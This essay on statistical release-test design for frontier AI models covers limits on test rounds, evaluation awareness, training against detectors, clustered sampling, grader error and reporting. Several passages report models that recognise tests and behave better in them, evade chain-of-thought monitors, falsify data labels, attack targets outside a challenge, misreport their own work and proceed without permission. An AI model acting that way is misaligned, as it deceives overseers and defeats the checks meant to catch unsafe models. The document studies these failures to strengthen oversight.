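These calculations assume that the developer knows that 10% of its candidates are aligned, which in practice it does not. A reader of the thought experiment objected that the ideas on the list probably succeed or fail together. Many of them will work if alignment is easy, and almost none will if it is hard. Each failure is therefore a reason to doubt the whole list, including the idea behind the candidate that eventually passes.

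Suppose it is equally likely that the developer's method yields 10% aligned candidates or none. A candidate passes with probability 18% if the method works and 10% if it does not, so a long run of failures suggests that it does not. The probability that a candidate is aligned when it passes after *k* failures is

0.09 × 0.82^*k* / (0.18 × 0.82^*k* + 0.10 × 0.90^*k*).

| Failures before the pass | Probability that the passing candidate is aligned |
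|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 20 | 11% |

If there is no limit on attempts and the developer does not report the number of failures, readers can only use the average, which is 25%. They will then trust a model that passed on the twenty-first attempt more than twice as much as they should, and trust a model that passed on the first attempt too little. Publishing the count gives readers the right figure and takes the developer almost no effort. The count needs to include informal runs of the same tests on earlier snapshots, because a failure in an informal run is just as informative as one in a formal round.

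With this uncertainty, a limit on rounds does slightly raise the share of released models that are aligned, because it more often stops a developer whose method does not work. On average, that share is 32% with a limit of one round, 30% with a limit of five and 25% with no limit.

### Related candidates and familiar tests

Training a frontier model from scratch is expensive, so a developer will rarely replace a failed candidate with an independent one. The developer is more likely to pick another snapshot from the same training run or repeat only the last stages of training. The new candidate will therefore probably have the same faults.

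In the extreme case, either all the snapshots are aligned or all are misaligned, and their results differ only by chance, depending on which test items the developer draws. A pass in the first round still implies a 50% probability that the model is aligned. A pass after one failure implies 10%, and a pass after two failures implies 1.2%. The probability falls because an aligned model would rarely fail that many times. The table shows the share of released models that are aligned under three responses to failure.

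| Maximum number of rounds | New independent candidate | Close relative of the failed candidate | Adjustment that only gets around the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 37% | 10% |
| 5 | 50% | 21% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| No limit | 50% | 10% | 10% |

A limit on the number of testing rounds therefore matters most when the candidates are closely related. Without one, a developer that keeps testing closely related versions of a misaligned model will eventually release one of them. If the developer's adjustments only help the model get around the test, a limit helps only if it allows a single round.

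A test also loses value as the training team gets to know it. The team may never train on the test items, but people who have read the failed answers know which situations cause trouble and can write training examples that resemble them. This was part of the dispute over Claude 4. Even the tests that OpenAI built after training GPT-6 Astra were new only once, because the developers of a later model could already have studied them and Astra's failures. (There are methods for using held-out data more than once, but they limit how much the developer learns each time.)

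### Release rounds compared with trial designs

In a group sequential trial, a drug that is useless at the first look is still useless at the fifth. Likewise, a misaligned candidate stays misaligned if it is retested unchanged, and in the extreme case of related snapshots, either all are misaligned or none are. If a test passes 10% of misaligned candidates, a misaligned candidate has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five independent rounds. To bring this back to 10%, the developer needs a stricter threshold in each round, as in the trial, so that each round passes only 2.1% of misaligned candidates.

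A similar guarantee is possible when the candidates change. If a misaligned candidate's chance of passing is at most *f* in every round, whatever happened in earlier rounds, the chance of any false pass in *n* rounds is at most *n* × *f*. This holds however many of the candidates are aligned, and even if the developer designs each one in response to the last failure. But *f* has to stay small from round to round, and reusing familiar test items or training against the test can raise it.

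The guarantee covers how often unsafe models pass. It doesn't give the probability that a model that passed is unsafe, just as alpha doesn't give the probability that a successful trial's result is wrong. In the thought experiment, the test passes 10% of misaligned models, yet half of the models that pass are misaligned because so many of the candidates were.

The analogy fails where trial designers combine data. At its fifth look, a group sequential trial uses data from all five groups of patients, because they all received the same treatment. A developer that has retrained its model cannot pool old and new results this way. LAGO does combine results from different versions, but a release decision concerns only the last version. MOST is the closer parallel because it tests the finished treatment in a separate trial. Earlier rounds can still help a developer estimate how well its methods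 work, as the calculation with ten failures shows.

Each new group in a clinical trial consists of people whose outcomes were not used to design the drug, whereas a developer can run the same test prompts on every candidate model. A model can also score better on a safety test without becoming safer in use. This problem doesn't arise when a trial measures survival, because a drug can improve that measurement only by helping patients.

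### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. If half of the misaligned candidates in the thought experiment recognise the test and always pass it, the false-pass rate rises from 10% to 55%, and a candidate that passes has only a 15% chance of being aligned. Starting again with independent candidates does not solve this, because each new one may also recognise the test. Discarding the failures mainly removes misaligned models that did not recognise the test, and about nine in ten of the misaligned models that pass did recognise it.

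Testers search a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for signs that it recognizes a test. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo could not rule out that the model behaved better in its tests than elsewhere.

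Apollo later had three days to test a nearly final version of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. GPT-5.5's rate at the high setting was 27.7%. Astra rarely misbehaved. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo nevertheless thought these low rates gave no substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment, given the model's awareness of being evaluated and the short time for testing.

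OpenAI calls a model's reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored "metagaming". OpenAI suggests that one can treat a test in which a model does this much like a test it saw in training. By that standard, using new items doesn't make a test held-out if the model metagames on it.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in it than in GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz regards the similar scores as a setback, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. He also thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always know when they are being tested unless the current approach changes. That prediction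 extrapolates from a few models, but the argument about the scores does not depend on it, because equal scores are weaker evidence of safety for the model that more often recognises the test.

A model that is aware of being tested might have behaved just as well without that awareness. When OpenAI simulated its employees' coding tasks, Astra expressed awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol in 2.8%. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer of the more serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer across all tasks. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain the improvement, though unexpressed awareness might. OpenAI warns that metagaming may not stay legible in the chain of thought.

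Recognising a test could also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge, for instance by trying to insert malicious code into open-source software. It did this in 60 of 499 samples when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, these results are much weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case, and it noted that models from other developers had wrongly called parts of their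 environment simulated before real security incidents.

### Validation and training

Developers can use a test for validation, to judge finished models, or for training, where its results shape the model's weights. The researcher behind the thought experiment argued that these uses differ in kind. Training searches for any change that gets the model past the test, including one that hides the fault. Drawing candidates at random and discarding those that fail involves no such search, so a misaligned model passes only at the test's error rate. A developer that detects misalignment can discard the model and try a different idea, which was the researcher's answer to the view that it must either stop AI development or train against the detector.

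Ordinary machine learning gives this some support. Researchers routinely choose between models by their validation scores, which tends to distort the scores far less than training on the same data would. Their choices aren't random, though, because they let earlier scores guide the next attempt and usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at a threshold. The researcher acknowledged this and still thought that validation was much closer to random sampling than to training. How close it is for a frontier model depends on how much the developer learns from each failure. A developer who sees the full set of failed answers can tell exactly what to change to get around the test, which is hard to work out from a bare "fail".

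Validation also achieves little if good candidates are rare or the test is poor. If 1% of candidates are aligned, and aligned candidates are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. The researcher accepted this, but suggested that several decent tests with independent errors could be as good as one excellent test.

Another critic argued that the models a developer would get without training against the test have no special status, and that the result depends on how many candidates are aligned, how many misaligned ones pass, and how many attempts the developer can make. Suppose that training against a test raised the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 60%, but made every candidate pass. The released model would be aligned with probability 60%, compared with 50% from validation alone, and it would take one round. If the developer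 had also kept back a second test with the original error rates, a model that passed it would be aligned with probability 93%, provided that training against the first test had not taught the model to pass the second.

Developers already train models to give answers that look good to human or AI judges, so they cannot avoid training on imperfect measures of good behaviour. Some researchers think developers might safely train against every available detector if the detectors are varied enough. Others reply that, without a measure kept out of training, nobody could tell whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its faults. The second position is stronger, because the first assumes that the detectors are independent, and that assumption needs checking. One proposed experiment would test it by training a model against a single detector, then measuring how much the bad behaviour declines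 and how much worse the other detectors become at finding what remains.

A measure can become less informative even when it is kept out of training. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's chain of thought during training. But Astra became better at controlling what it writes there as training went on, and its chain of thought revealed less about misbehaviour than Sol's did.

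## Writing a release-test plan with rounds, sample sizes and thresholds

Before the first round, a release-test plan sets the number of rounds and the highest acceptable false-pass probability for each. Multiplying these two numbers gives an upper limit on the chance of any false pass. The plan also sets rules that keep the false-pass probability in each round from rising. The table lists the steps in order, since each choice depends on earlier ones. The right-hand column gives an invented example for a coding agent, a model that works on a user's files by running commands.

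| Step | Choice in the illustration |
|---|---|
| 1. Define a round and a new candidate | One complete run on one frozen configuration; any change makes a new candidate |
| 2. State the harm and its tolerable rate | Deleting or overwriting a file the user told the agent to leave alone, in fewer than 0.1% of tasks |
| 3. Choose the hypothesis to reject | The true rate is 0.1% or more |
| 4. Set the maximum number of rounds | 5 |
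| 5. Divide the permitted error | 5% overall, 1% per round |
| 6. Set the power goal | 80% for a model with a true rate of 0.01% |
| 7. Compute the sample size and the permitted failures | 1,260 templates with 10 prompts each; at most 2 failures |
| 8. Reserve fresh items | Five sets and a spare, all written before round 1 |
| 9. Name who holds the plan and the items | An outside institute |
| 10. State what follows the last failure | No release from this training run |
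| 11. State how to log departures from the plan | A dated log, kept by the institute and published with the system card |

### Rounds and candidates

A round tests one exact configuration, which includes the model's weights, standing instructions, safeguards, tools and scaffold (the software around the model). Gringras found that a scaffold that splits a question among several calls to the model lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points on average, while two other scaffolds changed it by less than one point. A developer that changes any part of the configuration after a failure has therefore made a new candidate, and testing it starts a new round. The developer may still test as many snapshots as it likes on other items to find and fix faults, but those tests cannot result in a pass.

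Some rounds will break down for technical reasons, and a developer that can call any disappointing round a breakdown has no real limit on rounds. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faces a similar problem with medical devices that contain AI, whose makers can get planned updates authorised in advance. If an update misses its acceptance criteria, the maker must record the failure and leave the update out. It may repeat the test only if an analysis shows that the cause lay outside the authorised plan. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a study of damage done by AI agents, used a stricter rule. Once a held-out model had run, any repair to the test software ended that model's held-out status, and testing had to start again with another model.

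For a release test, the nearest equivalent is to restart the round with the spare set of items. Before anyone sees the scores, whoever holds the items should decide whether a run has broken down.

### The harm and its tolerable rate

The planners describe the harm precisely enough for two graders to agree on whether it occurred, then state the highest rate they would accept. If users gave the agent a million tasks a day, a rate of 0.1% would mean losing protected files in 1,000 of them. The planners should base the tolerable rate on this kind of estimate. If they base it on the number of prompts the developer can afford to run, it will reflect the testing budget rather than the harm to users.

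The planners also have to specify which tasks the failure rate covers, because a rate measured on tasks designed to provoke the fault does not represent ordinary use. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two popular sets of harmful requests with about 9,000 real user queries. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Kaur points out that the test prompts may still represent deliberate attacks well.

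Developers can make a test more like ordinary use by replaying real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message and had a newer OpenAI model write the next reply. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, a form of cheating, which the researchers predicted in 1.7 of 100,000 replies and later found in 35.2. If a test may understate the real rate fivefold, a developer that can tolerate a rate of 0.1% in use has to demonstrate a rate of at most 0.02% in the test, which takes five times as many prompts as demonstrating 0.1%.

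### The hypothesis to reject

Just as a drug trial starts from the assumption that the drug does not work, a release test should start from the assumption that the candidate is unsafe, meaning here that its failure rate is 0.1% or more. A pass rejects that assumption, so a type I error is a false pass. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) set up language model certification the same way in *Noisy but Valid*.

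If a developer instead presumed its model safe and looked for significant evidence of harm, it could pass almost any model by testing it on few prompts. Kaur calculates that a model that fails on 0.1% of prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. If the developer has to reject the hypothesis that the model is unsafe, even a flawless result on 520 prompts is not enough.

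### Dividing the error among rounds

The illustrative plan allows a 5% chance of a false pass across its five rounds, 1% for each. The shares can also be unequal, as long as the developer sets them before the first round. A developer that expects to pass in the first round could give that round 3% and the other four 0.5% each.

The size of each test grows much more slowly than the number of rounds. If the prompts are independent and the rule permits one failure, a plan with a single round at 5% needs about 4,740 prompts. With five rounds at 1%, each round needs about 6,640, and with ten rounds at 0.5%, each needs about 7,430. The supply of new prompts is the tighter constraint, because the developer has to prepare about 33,000 for five rounds and 74,000 for ten.

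### Permitted failures and power

The simplest rule is to pass a candidate that has no failures in *n* prompts. A model with exactly the tolerable failure rate of 0.1% passes with probability 0.999^*n*, which falls to 1% at about 4,600 independent prompts. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the tolerable rate, would pass only 63% of the time. The developer can raise that chance by allowing a few failures in a larger sample.

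| Failures permitted | Independent prompts needed for a 1% false-pass probability | Probability that a model with a true rate of 0.01% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,603 | 63% |
| 1 | 6,636 | 86% |
| 2 | 8,403 | 95% |
| 3 | 10,042 | 98% |

The test must therefore permit one failure to reach 80% power and two to reach 90%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the tolerable rate, would pass the one-failure test only 16% of the time.

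Inspectors who accept or reject batches of goods choose their samples in a similar way, and health workers have adapted the method to judge the coverage of health programmes. *The effect of clustering on lot quality assurance sampling* describes how managers set an upper and a lower threshold, with a maximum risk of misclassification at each. These four numbers determine the sample size and the number of failures allowed. The coding agent's plan uses an upper threshold of 0.1%, a lower threshold of 0.01%, a 1% risk of a false pass and a 20% risk of failing a good model.

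### Prompts built from one template

Writing 6,640 unrelated tasks is laborious, so testers often write fewer templates and vary the names, wording and details. Prompts from one template form a cluster, because a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others. Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. Kaur gives an example in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led Claude 2 to give a harmful response. Anthropic's testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the company did not report how many were harmful. Users receive individual answers, so the failure rate per answer matters, but readers cannot work it out from the reported figures.

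With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, which raises the number of prompts from 6,640 to about 12,600. Kaur warns that this conversion is only a rule of thumb when testers count failures, and recommends a beta-binomial model. In this model, each template has its own failure rate, and its prompts fail independently at that rate. The rate is close to zero for most templates and much higher for a few.

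Of the templates that produce any failure, nearly three in ten produce at least two, so a single bad template can easily exceed a limit of one failure. With 12,600 prompts and one permitted failure, a model at the tolerable rate would pass only 0.1% of the time, which is stricter than necessary, and a model ten times better would pass only about two thirds of the time, which is short of the power goal. With two permitted failures, the pass probabilities rise to 0.4% and 83%, so the illustrative plan permits two. About 11,100 prompts would be enough to meet both goals. The other 1,500 or so allow for a correlation of up to 0.15, but at 0.2 the false-pass probability would reach 1.6%.

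Under this rule, a pass is about 190 times as likely for the better model as for one at the tolerable rate. By Kaur's method, if releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the model seemed equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, the evidence must favour safety by a factor of at least 100 to justify release.

The usual methods for handling clusters work less well when failures are rare. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) computes error bars by repeatedly resampling whole questions, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. If no prompt fails, every resample also contains no failures, so the error bar has zero width. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, calculates standard errors for clustered data and the number of items needed for 80% power, but its standard power formula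 uses a normal approximation that is poor when there are only one or two failures. Planners can estimate the correlation within clusters from an older model that fails more often, though the new model's failures may cluster differently. They also have to specify their statistical model. In *Choosing a Cluster Sampling Design for Lot Quality Assurance Sampling Surveys*, Hund, Bedrick and Pagano (2015) compare three ways of building clustering into an acceptance test, which differ in the distribution they assume and in how they express clustering.

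### Fresh items for each round

The 1% assigned to a round is the probability that a random sample of prompts misses the faults of a given unsafe candidate. It also applies to the second candidate, however the developer changed the model between rounds, as long as the second sample is independent of everything the developer knew. If the second round reuses the first round's prompts, the 1% no longer holds, because the developer may have corrected only the answers to those prompts.

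When a developer reuses test data, even pass-or-fail results can mislead. In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) simulated a developer that tested 50 changes to a prediction model on the same 100 observations and learned only whether each change had passed. Every possible change made the model worse, but the developer deliberately looked for ones that suited the test data. With no correction for repeated testing, it got at least one change approved as an improvement in 75% of simulations, although the model's accuracy fell on average.

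That developer continued after each approval and learned from it which direction to take. A release plan ends at the first pass, so a developer that receives only pass or fail knows nothing before a later round except that all earlier candidates failed. The candidates it would submit after one, two or three failures therefore don't depend on which prompts the set contains, and in this special case dividing the error works even with reused items. But a developer that knows only that its model failed can hardly tell what to repair. With fresh items, the holder can hand over the failed prompts and answers after each round without affecting the next one.

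The templates also have to be new, because a developer that has seen the model fail a task can train it on other versions of that task. In the illustration, the planners write templates for all six sets before the first round and assign them to the sets at random. That way, no set is likely to be much easier than another, and nobody can make later sets easier after a failure.

### Custody of the plan and the items

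The plan needs a date that the developer cannot change. In the machine-learning study *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), the researchers archived a file of thresholds, test sets and statistical methods, together with the file's hash, before each measurement. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The researchers used MD5, but someone can construct two files with the same MD5 hash, so a developer should use a stronger method such as SHA-256. A hash proves little if only the developer has it, so the developer should deposit it with an outside body on the day it completes the plan.

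Someone outside the training team must hold the test items until the round that uses them. The FDA asks device makers to describe the controls that keep test data away from the people developing the model. ICH asks sponsors of adaptive trials to specify who may see interim results and where records of that access will be kept. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an account of practice among leading developers, favours separating the assessment team from the development team. A holder outside the company, like a trial's independent monitoring committee, gives stronger protection, because both teams work for a company that wants to launch its model.

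The holder still has to send the prompts to the model, which usually runs on the developer's servers, and those servers may log them. Using fresh items in each round limits the harm from a leak, since each set has to stay secret only until its round is over. Some items are also too dangerous to publish. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, recommend that developers show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and include that body's statement in their report.

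### The last failure and departures from the plan

After the fifth failure, the plan could require a new training run, restrict the model to vetted users or refer the decision to a named outside body. A sixth round at 1% would raise the total false-pass probability to 6%, and a second plan with its own 5% would raise it to 10%. If the developer starts a second plan, it should count the rounds under both in its report. In *Located but Not Releasable*, the researchers wrote a conclusion for every possible outcome beforehand. All three of their early checks failed, and each failure determined the design of the next stage.

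For each departure, the log should record the date, the change, the reason, who approved it, and whether that person had seen any relevant results. The same researchers archived every amendment before collecting the data it governed. ICH asks for a similar account after a trial, including how many interim looks took place and when, whether the committee followed the planned rules, and any steps taken to limit the harm from a deviation. A departure need not ruin a test if readers can judge its effect. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the usage data, but disclosed that the forecasts reflected a change they made to their method after the model's release.

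Testers may depart from the plan by turning a pass into a failure if they notice something alarming that no threshold covers, because this can only make false passes rarer. The plan should forbid turning a failure into a pass, because that raises the probability of a false pass by an unknown amount.

An outside review before the first round can reduce the need for departures from the plan. Reviewers of the first plan for *No Task Fails Every Time* led the researchers to settle five choices they had left open, including the smallest number of cases from which they would calculate a miss rate.

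### Errors by the grader

No one can read 12,600 long transcripts quickly, so developers often use another language model as the grader. It will miss some failures and flag some harmless answers. Feng, Shen and colleagues correct for this with a smaller sample that people have labelled. If the grader flags a share *TPR* of real failures and a share *FPR* of harmless answers, and the tolerable rate is *r*, a model at that rate will have

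*FPR* + (*TPR* − *FPR*) × *r*

of its answers flagged. The researchers estimate the two shares from the labelled sample and make the threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. One of their examples has a tolerable failure rate of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 from the grader.

This correction is of little use when the tolerable failure rate is 0.1%. If the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, it will flag 1.09% of answers from a model at the tolerable rate and 1.01% from a model that fails a tenth as often. Even with 1,000 labelled harmless answers, the standard error of the estimated 1% false-flag rate is about 0.3 percentage points, four times the difference between those two figures. The researchers caution that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*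 (2025) finds that a corrected AI grader improves most on human grading alone when about half the answers are failures.

People should therefore check every answer the grader flags, about 130 per round in the illustration. This leaves only the failures the grader misses. If it misses 10% of failures, the test generally needs about 11% more prompts, but the illustrative plan has enough surplus to keep the false-pass probability under 1%.

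If results depend on which model does the grading or how its instructions are worded, adding more prompts does not remove that source of error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that in safety and ideology tasks, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for such choices. Ordinary confidence intervals also became less reliable as samples grew, because they narrowed around an estimate that still contained the grader's error. The planners should try several graders in a small pilot, then settle on the grader and its instructions before the first round.

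### Several harms at once

A developer may test for ten harms, each with its own threshold, and require the candidate to pass all ten tests. The developer does not need to divide the 1% among the tests, because a candidate that is unsafe in one respect still has to pass the test for that harm, which it does at most 1% of the time. A correction is necessary only if passing any one of the ten tests would be enough. Feng, Pennello and colleagues use a joint test of this kind for a medical model that has to improve at ranking patients by risk and also keep its average prediction accurate.

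Requiring a model to pass all ten tests reduces power. If a good model passes each test with probability 86% and the results are independent, it passes all ten only 21% of the time. To pass all ten 80% of the time, it needs about a 98% chance on each test, which takes about 10,040 independent prompts per harm, with three failures permitted in each test.

If the plan used an average score, a good result on social bias could hide a bad one on weapons, though the average would be easier to pass. Gringras estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras concluded that this did not support using a single score for release decisions.

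### Capabilities that experts judge

Tests of dangerous capabilities often have no single failure to count, and the outcome depends on expert judgement. A plan can still specify who the experts are, what they will read, what scale they will use and which ratings lead to which conclusion. Anthropic left this last point open for Mythos 5.1.

The planners might decide to treat the coding agent as capable of helping to make biological weapons if at least two of six experts rate its help at 3 or more. The experts could rate transcripts from an older model at the same time, without knowing which model wrote which. Their expectations about the new model would then be less likely to influence the ratings. The plan should also specify how hard the testers will try to bring out the model's ability.

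The number of transcripts alone isn't enough to calculate the false-pass probability for such a panel. The developer would have to have the panel judge many models whose abilities the developer already knew, and see how often the experts were wrong. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to disclose notable disagreements and how long the developer allowed for interpreting the results before deployment. Readers would have a reason to trust the panel less if it had only two days to interpret the results.

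### Red teaming without a fixed sample

Kaur counts a red teamer's entire campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the attempts are not independent when each is based on the response to the last. To repeat the campaign independently, another team has to start from the beginning without knowing what the first one found. The plan therefore fixes the number of campaigns and, for each, the number of people, the number of working days and the access to the model.

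A campaign's value depends on how often it would find the harm in an unsafe model and how often in an acceptable one. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign finds the harm in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. An unsafe model would then pass two independent campaigns 1% of the time and an acceptable one 81% of the time, so two campaigns could meet both goals of the illustrative plan. But a high rate of successful attacks isn't enough to make a test informative, because if red teamers also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, an acceptable model would pass both campaigns only about 2% of the time.

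The developer can measure the first probability on a reference model known to have the fault, though that model may be easier to catch than a candidate that recognises tests and behaves better in them. To show with 95% confidence that campaigns succeed at least 90% of the time, the developer would need 29 successful campaigns in a row, and few developers are likely to pay for so many. Without them, the plan should let red teaming turn a pass into a failure but give no false-pass probability for a campaign that finds nothing.

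### Harms too rare to measure

For a catastrophic harm, the tolerable rate may be far below 0.1%. If it is one in 100,000, a test that permits no failures needs about 460,000 independent prompts per round to keep the false-pass probability at 1%. With 100,000 prompts, which Kaur takes as a practical maximum, a model that fails at that rate would have a 37% chance of showing no failures.

Automated grading can cover larger samples of ordinary conversations. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in about 0.003% or more of ChatGPT traffic. But ordinary conversations may contain few or no serious attempts to build a weapon, so a low rate of misaligned behaviour in them is weak evidence of how the model would respond to such an attempt.

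*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes importance sampling, which can greatly reduce the number of samples needed per prompt. The researchers steer a model towards harmful answers, then weight each answer to correct for the steering. An answer that steering makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of an answer. The method may miss harmful answers that steering rarely produces, and testers still have to choose the right prompts.

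If no feasible test can show that the true rate is within the tolerable rate, the planners should say so before testing and name the other evidence they will rely on, such as limits on who can use the model. Raising the tolerable rate until a test becomes feasible would hide the problem.

### Entries in the finished report

Reports on frontier models often lack the figures that readers need to check a clean result. In a preliminary review of nine reports, Kaur found only one result for a yes-or-no harm that gave the exact numbers of both failures and trials. None of the reports gave the information on clustering needed to interpret such a result. The entries below are invented examples of what the coding agent's report might contain if the agent passed in its third round.

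| Subject | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rounds | Round 1: 31 failures in 12,600 prompts. Round 2: 6 failures. Round 3: 1 failure, a pass. The plan allowed five rounds and at most two failures in a round. |
| Failure rate | At most 0.08% on tasks of this kind, with 99% confidence. This assumes a correlation of 0.1 within templates and a grader that catches 90% of failures. |
| Grader | The grader flagged 131 answers in round 3. Two people read each one and confirmed 1 failure. Before round 1, the grader had caught 276 of 300 known failures. |
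| Several harms | The candidate met the separate threshold for each of four harms. We did not calculate an average. |
| Expert judgement | One of six experts rated the model's help with biological weapons at 3 or more. Two such ratings would have led to restricted release. The dissenting expert's reasons follow in full. |
| Red teaming | Two teams worked separately for ten days each and found no failure. The same procedure succeeded in 7 of 8 campaigns against a model with a known fault. This is too few to give a false-pass probability. |
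| A harm too rare to measure | The tolerable rate is one in 10 million. We found no failures in 100,000 prompts, which cannot establish that rate. The release decision relies on access controls, described separately. |
| Departures | A server failed after 3,100 prompts in round 2. The institute restarted the round with the spare set before anyone had seen a score. |

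## When the number of rounds should stay open

The coding agent's plan ends after five rounds, and critics could object to any fixed number. Developers learn about dangers by testing, so a limit could leave a danger undiscovered. New hazards also become known after a plan is complete. OpenAI built its hacking test with a planted second target only after the Hugging Face incident, so no earlier plan could have included that test.

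Tests also go out of date. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, an abstract reasoning benchmark on which its predecessor had scored 7.8%. If a safety test went out of date as quickly, items written before the first round might be too easy by the fifth.

A limit also changes the developer's incentives. Once a developer has failed four rounds and would lose an expensive training run by failing the fifth, it has a strong reason to argue that the threshold was too strict or that a technical breakdown caused a bad result. An outside holder of the plan can reject these arguments, but then comes under pressure to accept them.

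### Limiting passes but not searches

Most of these objections concern limits on testing in general, but the plan limits only the rounds in which a candidate can pass. The developer and outside testers can keep searching for failures before, between and after the rounds, and a serious finding can stop the release at any time. Extra searching can only prevent a pass, so it does not raise the probability of a false pass, just as a nonbinding futility rule does not raise the probability of a false positive in a trial.

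The holder can address a new hazard by adding a test that the next candidate must also pass. If an old test has become too easy, the holder can add a harder one and keep the old one. The holder should add these tests before seeing the candidate's results, and should never replace a test with an easier one.

Unlimited searching makes it more likely that an acceptable model will be rejected. If each red-teaming campaign wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable models, only 35% of them pass ten independent campaigns. The plan should therefore state how serious a finding must be to stop a release, and a second team should try to reproduce any such finding.

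### A fault found shortly before release

In September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a planned October launch. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). An open-ended search stopped this release, and OpenAI did not lower its standard to keep to the schedule.

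Repairs are harder to fit into a plan. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol in November, OpenAI found that the models had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz considers the problem partly mitigated. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also made substantial changes in the last three to four days before the launch, and that one of its staff believes some early reviewers missed them. Those late changes may have been unrelated to safety, but under the coding agent's plan any change creates a new candidate.

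Suppose the coding agent passes its third round, and a red team then discovers that it deletes protected files when the instructions are in Welsh, which blocks the release. The developer repairs the fault in three days, and the agent goes into the fourth round with fresh items. So far, limiting passes while leaving the search for faults open works well.

If the agent had passed in the fifth round instead, there would be no round left to test the repaired version. The developer would have to abandon a model that is probably safer than the one that passed, or ask for a sixth round and exceed the permitted error. The developer would also have had a reason not to look for faults after the fifth round, so a fixed limit on rounds can discourage a search it isn't meant to affect. A better plan would always allow another round but make each one harder to pass than the last.

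The next round should also include a new test for the fault that stopped the last candidate. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its own work, a fault that resembles one of the two in GPT-6.1 Astra.

### An allowance that shrinks with each round

If the plan permits a total false-pass probability of α, it can give round *k* the share

α_*k* = α × 6/(π²*k*²).

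The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to π²/6, so the shares add up to α even if the rounds never end. The table applies these shares to the coding agent, with α at 5%, independent prompts and one permitted failure. A good model is again one that fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tenth of the tolerable rate.

| Round | False-pass probability allowed | Prompts needed | Probability that a good model passes |
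|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 5,340 | 90% |
| 2 | 0.76% | 6,950 | 85% |
| 3 | 0.34% | 7,870 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 9,020 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 10,540 | 72% |

The first five rounds take about 37,700 prompts, compared with 33,000 for five equal rounds at 1%, and leave 0.55% for all later rounds. From the fourth round on, power falls below the 80% goal, so the plan would have to permit two failures in a larger sample, about 10,500 prompts in round 4.

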